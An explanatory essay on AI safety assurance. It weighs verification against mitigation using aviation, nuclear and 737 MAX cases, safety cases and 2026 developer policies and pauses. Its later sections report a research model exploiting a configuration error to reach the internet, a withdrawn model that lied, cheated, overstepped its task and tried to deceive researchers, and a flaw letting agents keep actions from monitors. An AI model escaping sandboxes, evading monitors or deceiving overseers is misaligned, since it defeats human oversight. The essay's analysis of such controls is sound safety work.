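A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its assumptions hold. Suppose a developer proves that this probability is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof's assumptions fail, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. Failed assumptions therefore add a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which makes the total risk about 10,000 times the proven one.

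Error rates in research and medicine can help us judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

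Machine-checked proofs should contain fewer mistakes of this sort. Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, model and calculations. A proof checker removes most errors from the calculations, so most of the remaining risk is in the theory and the model, which are part of the trusted base.

More work on the proof would therefore achieve almost nothing in this example. Lowering the proven risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would leave the real risk at about 1 in 100,000. Checking the assumptions until the chance that they fail is 1 in 10,000 would reduce the real risk to about 1 in a million. A safeguard that still works when the assumptions fail, and cuts the risk in that case from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, would have the same effect.

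Ord and colleagues argue that doubts about an argument should raise a stated risk of almost zero, because practically any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that such doubts could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated. For larger risks, the correction hardly matters. It might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, which would not affect anyone's decision.

Assessors who don't know how a system would behave if the argument for its reliability is wrong may have to assume the worst. Bishop and colleagues give a formula for doing this. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, but knows nothing about its failure rate if that is wrong. The system might then fail every time, so the assessor can claim only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 100. Reducing the 1% doubt would lower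 that bound, but claiming a failure rate even lower than 1 in 100,000 would barely change it.

The limit of one failure in 1,000 demands for Sizewell B's main protection software was a response to a similar problem. The original requirement was one in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that the weaker figure would be enough, partly because the backup system could be credited with higher reliability than before. The regulators accepted this, and extensive testing later supported the weaker figure.

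### Anticipation and resilience

The calculations so far require numbers that may not be available. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought this was the usual situation with new technology. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means preventing predicted harms, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. He argued that governments relied too much on anticipation.

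In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less prediction. It depends on general resources such as knowledge, wealth and good communications, which also help against dangers nobody foresaw.

Wildavsky's distinction between anticipation and resilience differs from the one between verification and mitigation. Verifying a system against a specification is anticipation, because somebody has to state the requirement in advance. But a mitigation such as a guard that holds payments to new accounts also anticipates a particular danger. Backups are closer to what Wildavsky meant by resilience, because they help no matter what damaged the records.

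Wildavsky's main argument was that people learn much of what they know about safety through trial and error. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of several books on risk, quotes his complaint that policy at the time amounted to "trial without error". He also held that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, since otherwise it cannot adapt to new dangers. Prevention also uses resources that might have saved more lives elsewhere. The Econlib article cites an estimate that, for a 45-year-old factory worker, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

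According to Short, Wildavsky did favour anticipation when people can predict what will happen and also know what to do about it. If only one of these holds, he recommended more resilience and less anticipation. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) also argued for anticipation when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, because people must prevent the difficulties from which they could not recover.

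Short found the case for taking small risks to learn about large ones mostly convincing, but thought Wildavsky took it too far. Adding up benefits and harms across a society ignores whether the people harmed by the errors share in the benefits. Wildavsky also assumed that companies would learn from their mistakes in ways that make everyone safer, although their short-term interests often lead them to do otherwise. Short also pointed out that active governments' monitoring, which is a form of anticipation, produced some of the improvement in public health.

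Wildavsky's reasons for anticipation can conflict when applied to AI. People might never recover from a permanent loss of control over AI, which is a reason to prevent it. But they can't predict in any detail how it would happen, so preventive measures are likely to target the wrong causes. The most promising measures are those that need few predictions, such as restricting what an AI can access or not deploying it. The reasons conflict much less for the payment agent's errors. The company understands payments to unapproved accounts well enough to prevent them, and it can rely on backups and refunds for errors it has not thought of.

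### What tips the balance

Wider use makes both kinds of spending more valuable. If the company started with an expected loss of a million dollars a year instead of 100,000, the best amounts in the first example would rise from 3,640 dollars each to 9,000. But the cost of some mitigation grows with the number of actions. If a clerk's review costs 10 cents an action, reviewing all of the agent's work costs 365,000 dollars a year at 10,000 actions a day and 36.5 million at a million actions a day. Repairing the agent or writing a program that checks payments costs the same at either volume. Large-scale use therefore favours verification and automatic safeguards over human review.

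Irreversible losses favour prevention. Suppose 80,000 dollars of the original 100,000-dollar expected loss comes from harms that recovery cannot reduce. In thousands of dollars,

total cost = (80 + 20 / (1 + m)) / (1 + v) + v + m.

The best plan is now to spend about $8,700 on verification and $440 on recovery. This doesn't weaken the case for guards that stop an action before it does harm, because they prevent both reversible and irreversible losses.

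Such losses are hard to price. Cook and Graham observed that the theory of insurance and self-protection dealt with goods that people can replace at a market price, and that no similar theory existed for irreplaceable goods. If the possible loss has no upper limit, the expected loss has none either, and the model would justify spending any amount to make the loss slightly less likely.

This leads to an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone could block almost anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. These probabilities are contested and come largely from expert judgement. The paper argues that decision-makers have to work with such estimates anyway when doing nothing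 is also a choice. That seems right, and it is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much to spend on it.

The speed of a failure determines which mitigations are worth funding. If a fault does all its harm within a minute, staff who need an hour to respond cannot reduce the loss, and training them to respond in half an hour would make no difference. An automatic limit on payments still helps. The company has more reason to verify that limit than a safeguard that people supervise, because no one will have time to step in if the limit fails.

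Frequent updates reduce the value of verifying the model. A company that replaces its model four times a year, and must verify each version from scratch, has to divide its yearly verification budget among four versions. In the earlier table, this makes verification a quarter as effective, and the company should spend nearly twice as much on mitigation as on verification. If it replaces the model every month, verification is only a twelfth as effective and no longer worth buying. Verifying a guard remains worthwhile, because the guard can stay the same when the model changes.

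Delaying deployment can cost more than the failures it prevents. If the agent saves the company 1,000 dollars a day, three more months of verification cost about 90,000 dollars in lost savings. Even if the verification eliminated the agent's original expected loss of 36,500 dollars a year, the company would need about two and a half years to recover that money, and it would have replaced the model long before then. Deploying the agent with tight limits would be more sensible. But when the losses fall on other people, the company has to weigh its savings against their losses, and it is likely to deploy too soon.

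### Safeguards and proofs that encourage risk

People may take more risks when they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. In the model, this can be rational. For example, a company spends 9,000 dollars on verification and nothing on mitigation, which leaves an expected loss of 10,000 dollars. A supplier then gives it a free guard that stops nine failures in ten. With the same verification, its expected loss would fall to 1,000 dollars. But most of that verification now saves less than it costs, so the cheapest plan is to cut it to about 2,160 dollars, with an expected loss of about 3,160 dollars.

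The guard still makes the company safer, though by less than it could have. But if the guard doesn't work, the company's expected loss is now 31,600 dollars, more than three times what it was before the guard arrived. The loss grew because the company cut its verification, believing the guard protected it.

Ehrlich and Yin describe a similar effect in American health care. Most hospitals must treat emergency patients whether or not they can pay, which gives some people a reason to go without insurance. Making those people buy insurance can lead them to do less to protect their health. These conclusions come from economic theory and simulations, so they make risk compensation plausible for AI but do not show how large it is.

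The incidents that Anthropic discovered in July 2026 suggest risk compensation, but they are not a clear case of it because the company had a separate reason to remove its models' usual safeguards. Still, the absence of those safeguards seemed acceptable because the company was confident that the tests were isolated. It presumably would not have run the same tests if it had known that the internet connection was open.

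Proofs and calculations can create false confidence in the same way. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far greater than that, so the number could not show how safe the experiment was, even if it was safe.

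The danger is that a developer treats such a number, like a favourable test result, as a reason to remove other protection. In the earlier example, the proof's assumptions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but the risk was 1 in 100,000 because a catastrophe was unlikely even if they failed. Suppose safeguards made it unlikely, and the developer removes them because the proof seems to make them unnecessary. If a catastrophe would then be certain whenever the assumptions failed, the real risk would rise to 1 in 1,000, while the proven risk would still be 1 in a billion.

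Better incentives can offset some of this. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, recalls Ehrlich and Becker's surprising result that people with insurance may spend more on self-protection. Ehrlich and Yin explain that this depends largely on whether insurers monitor their customers' self-protection and reward it with lower premiums. An insurer that charged every company the same price for covering an AI agent would give them no reason to reduce p. An insurer that inspected each agent's test results and incident records could charge less for a more reliable agent, so companies would still gain from verification after buying insurance.

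## How aviation, nuclear power and AI developers combine the two

Airliners and nuclear reactors have relied on software for decades, although nobody can measure its reliability to the level that safety requires. The aviation and nuclear industries verify the software as far as they can and have other safeguards in case it fails. Frontier AI developers have begun to copy parts of this approach, but outsiders check much less of their work.

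### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours started from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident in a million hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that about 100 different failure conditions could destroy an aircraft, and allowed each a hundredth of the total:

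1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour.

Regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. A "major" failure, which the crew can handle but which makes their work harder, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

Redundancy makes the target achievable for hardware, because two pumps that wear out independently will hardly ever fail in the same hour. But running the same program on two computers doesn't protect against its bugs, because both copies contain them.

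Regulators therefore accept compliance with DO-178C instead of asking for a software failure rate. This industry standard prescribes how developers must build and check aircraft software, with more work required for software whose failure would do more harm. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points to the standard's warning that completing this work does not provide a failure rate for the software.

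For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the payment company's guard approves a payment if the account is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. Three tests are enough: one payment that meets both conditions, one that fails only because the account is unlisted, and one that fails only because the amount is too large. A guard that ignored the limit would fail the last test, but none of the tests would reveal that the limit was too high.

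Daniels and Tudor defend the decision to leave out failure rates with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. A statistician could reply that those hours did not represent real use, because they contained no leap day. But engineers would have to know that leap days matter before they could correct the test.

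Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that assurance by process fell far short of what airliners needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years, nobody has blamed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service on a failure of software assured this way to implement its requirements correctly. Tudor's company sells verification tools, but the record is still impressive. However, pilots and redundant systems also contributed to it, and it took decades to accumulate, whereas an AI developer with a new process has no such record.

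Redundancy covers some of the faults that the development process may miss. The Airbus A320, for example, has two types of flight-control computer from different manufacturers, and a mechanical backup for the rudder and tailplane. According to Daniels and Tudor, Europe's aviation regulator told a meeting that it would not accept a good development process as the only protection against a shared fault that disables all flight controls. The regulator promotes separately written software but does not require it, and its American counterpart takes a different view. Daniels and Tudor are sceptical of separately written software because separate teams often make the same mistakes and would all start from the same requirements.

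### The mitigation that failed on the 737 MAX

Daniels and Tudor consider those requirements the weak point. In 1993 an A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because its software followed a requirement to delay the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight.

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. It used only one of the two available sensors. False readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

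Boeing had counted on pilots to mitigate a mistaken MCAS activation by recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moved the tailplane. It therefore classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. As a result, the rule against catastrophic single faults did not apply, and one sensor seemed enough.

American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault that caused it. In a real flight, the fault also set off alerts about speed and altitude and made the control column shake to warn of a stall, so pilots faced a harder problem than the one Boeing had tested.

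Some invented figures show how much depended on the pilots. If the sensor fails in this way once in a million hours and pilots recover 999 times out of 1,000, the aircraft crashes once in a billion hours and meets the target. If they recover only half the time, it crashes once in 2 million hours, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Further checks of the MCAS code against its requirements would not have revealed how often pilots would recover.

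Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time it detected a steep pitch. Regulators also required simulator training for pilots. The payment company's clerks are a similar mitigation, because their value depends on how they perform on an ordinary working day. The company could measure this by adding false invoices to a busy afternoon's work without warning the clerks.

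### A cap on claims for nuclear software

Nuclear regulators limit how reliable an operator can claim its software to be. For a single software-based system, even one built to the highest standards, an international standard suggests a limit of about 1 failure in every 10,000 times the reactor needs the system to act. A group of regulators that includes Britain's treats any stronger claim with extreme caution.

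The cap makes a second system necessary. Software at the cap would miss Sizewell B's target of 1 failure in 10 million demands by a factor of 1,000, and more verification would not help because the operator would get no credit for it.

Sizewell B's main system received credit for only 1 in 1,000, so its hard-wired backup had to supply the rest:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

British regulators objected when the designers of the EPR, a newer type of reactor, proposed to rely mainly on computers. The designers then added a backup safety system that uses no software, so a programming mistake cannot disable both the computers and the backup.

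Operators still have to verify the software to claim the credit the cap allows. British regulators expect evidence that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and they expect people independent of the developers to analyse and test the finished program.

A cap ends arguments over figures that no feasible test could support and makes a diverse backup the only way to meet a strict target, though it can seem unfair to an operator with unusually good evidence. The payment company could adopt the same rule by never assuming that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions, whatever the tests showed. Its safeguards would then have to catch all but 1 in 10,000 failures to keep escaped failures to 1 in 10 million actions.

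### What a safety case must argue

Operators in both industries present their evidence in a structured way. Several AI developers want to do the same with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a given context, so a case for the payment agent would not cover the same model in a hospital. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and suggests that a case would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

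Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For the payment agent, part of a case might be:

- Claim: the agent cannot pay an account outside the approved list.
- Argument: every payment goes through a guard that refuses unlisted accounts, and the agent cannot change the list.
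- Evidence: a proof about the guard's code, a search for other routes to the bank, and records of who can edit the list.

A reviewer who doubts the claim can see what to check. For example, if the agent can persuade a clerk to edit the list, the argument fails even though the proof is correct.

Lee and colleagues explain why cases of this kind are harder to write for AI. Aircraft engineers work from a specification and can list most hazards in advance, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company may also rely on a supplier that updates the model without notice, so the case may describe a version no longer in use. Where nobody can define the right answer, developers often argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces, which may never have been assessed for safety.

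### OpenAI's rules for training

After the breaches of July 2026, OpenAI proposed on 28 September that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

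The documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers use alignment training to try to make the model behave as they intend, which lowers p, the failure probability per action. They search the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and limit how often the model may recognise that it is in a test. The Indian Express adds that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

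Containment and monitoring are mitigations. OpenAI recommends using models from the training runs to attack its own sandboxes, so that it finds gaps before the models find them unprompted. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a training run must pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

According to 卜, a colleague must then look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

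These rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI also resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines and while still putting them into practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had cut the training off from the internet and used teams of agents to test the new barriers. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

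On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, described another weakness, found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the repairs. Until someone verifies them, the monitoring is partly an assumed mitigation, as the pilots' response was on the 737 MAX.

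OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitors during training, because it is less certain of the model's alignment then. After release, alignment and the controls built into the product matter more. This is practical, since a model in training needs little access and a released agent needs to reach its user's files. But it also means that safety after release depends more on the model's own behaviour, which is the hardest part to verify.

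OpenAI has since given more outsiders access, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion" and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

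| | What people verify | What limits the harm if it fails | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | The requirements, code and tests | Redundant computers, mechanical controls, pilots | Developers and regulators |
| Nuclear protection software | The development process and the finished program | A separate, simpler shutdown system | Independent assessors and regulators |
| OpenAI's models in training | The model's behaviour in tests, the strength of the sandboxes | Sandboxes, monitors, automatic pauses | Senior staff, a board committee, outside assessors that OpenAI chose |

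### Company promises and legal duties

Before safety cases, developers wrote general policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early ones set conditions for halting development and deployment if mitigations were insufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

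Anthropic once promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

The same evidence of danger can therefore lead to a pause when Anthropic is ahead and only to a report when it isn't. This exception makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when a developer has most reason to skimp on safety. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. The company also plans to check a sample of its training data and rewards against the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It aims to catch serious inconsistencies that Claude can detect,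 so the check relies partly on an AI's judgement.

Laws now require some of this work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The Act therefore requires both verification and mitigation, but it does not set a maximum failure rate. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act focuses on disclosure and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

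The scope of these duties matters as much as their content. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework applies the company's risk process to released models but to internal use only in some cases, and the July breaches happened in internal tests.

Illinois's audit requirement could bring AI closer to the nuclear model of independent checking, but how much an audit adds depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy would approve a company that faithfully followed a weak one. Letting the auditor attack the sandbox, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitoring, provides evidence about the safeguard itself.

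### Pausing and withholding

If neither verification nor mitigation is good enough, a developer can withhold the system. This keeps N, the number of actions in the formula for expected loss, at zero until the developer releases it. Withholding the system protects customers, but the model might still harm outsiders during training or testing, so the developer may need to pause that work too.

The 737 MAX shows the risk of not pausing operations while a fault is being fixed. After the first crash, the American regulator reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It estimated that, without a repair, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

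OpenAI has paused training twice. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The second pause followed an incident in September in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from the new security work. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

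OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later.

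Testing was enough to support withholding the model, although it could not have proved the model safe. A handful of failures in a few hundred actions is enough to show that failures are common, while only a very long record without failures can show that they are rare. Modest tests are therefore most useful for supporting a decision to withhold a model.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). He also proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

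How long a pause must last depends on what the developer is waiting for. Six weeks may be enough to fix a sandbox vulnerability or extend monitoring to more systems. Nobody expects researchers to find a way to prove a frontier model safe in that time, so a developer that waited for one might never resume.

Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose its benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress, who thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. The two sides differ partly over whether developers can make such systems safe. Amodei believes they can, and says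 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Whether the objection about competitors holds depends on how much work moves to them. Suppose a careful developer withdraws its payment agent, and a rival's agent causes three times as much harm per action. Total harm then rises if more than a third of the work moves to the rival, and falls if less does. This calculation leaves out what the careful developer learns or repairs during the pause, which may reduce harm for years afterwards.

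Rules binding every developer would largely remove this problem in the countries that enforced them. OpenAI has proposed common standards requiring a company to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, so for now a company would largely judge for itself whether it had reached the point where it must stop.
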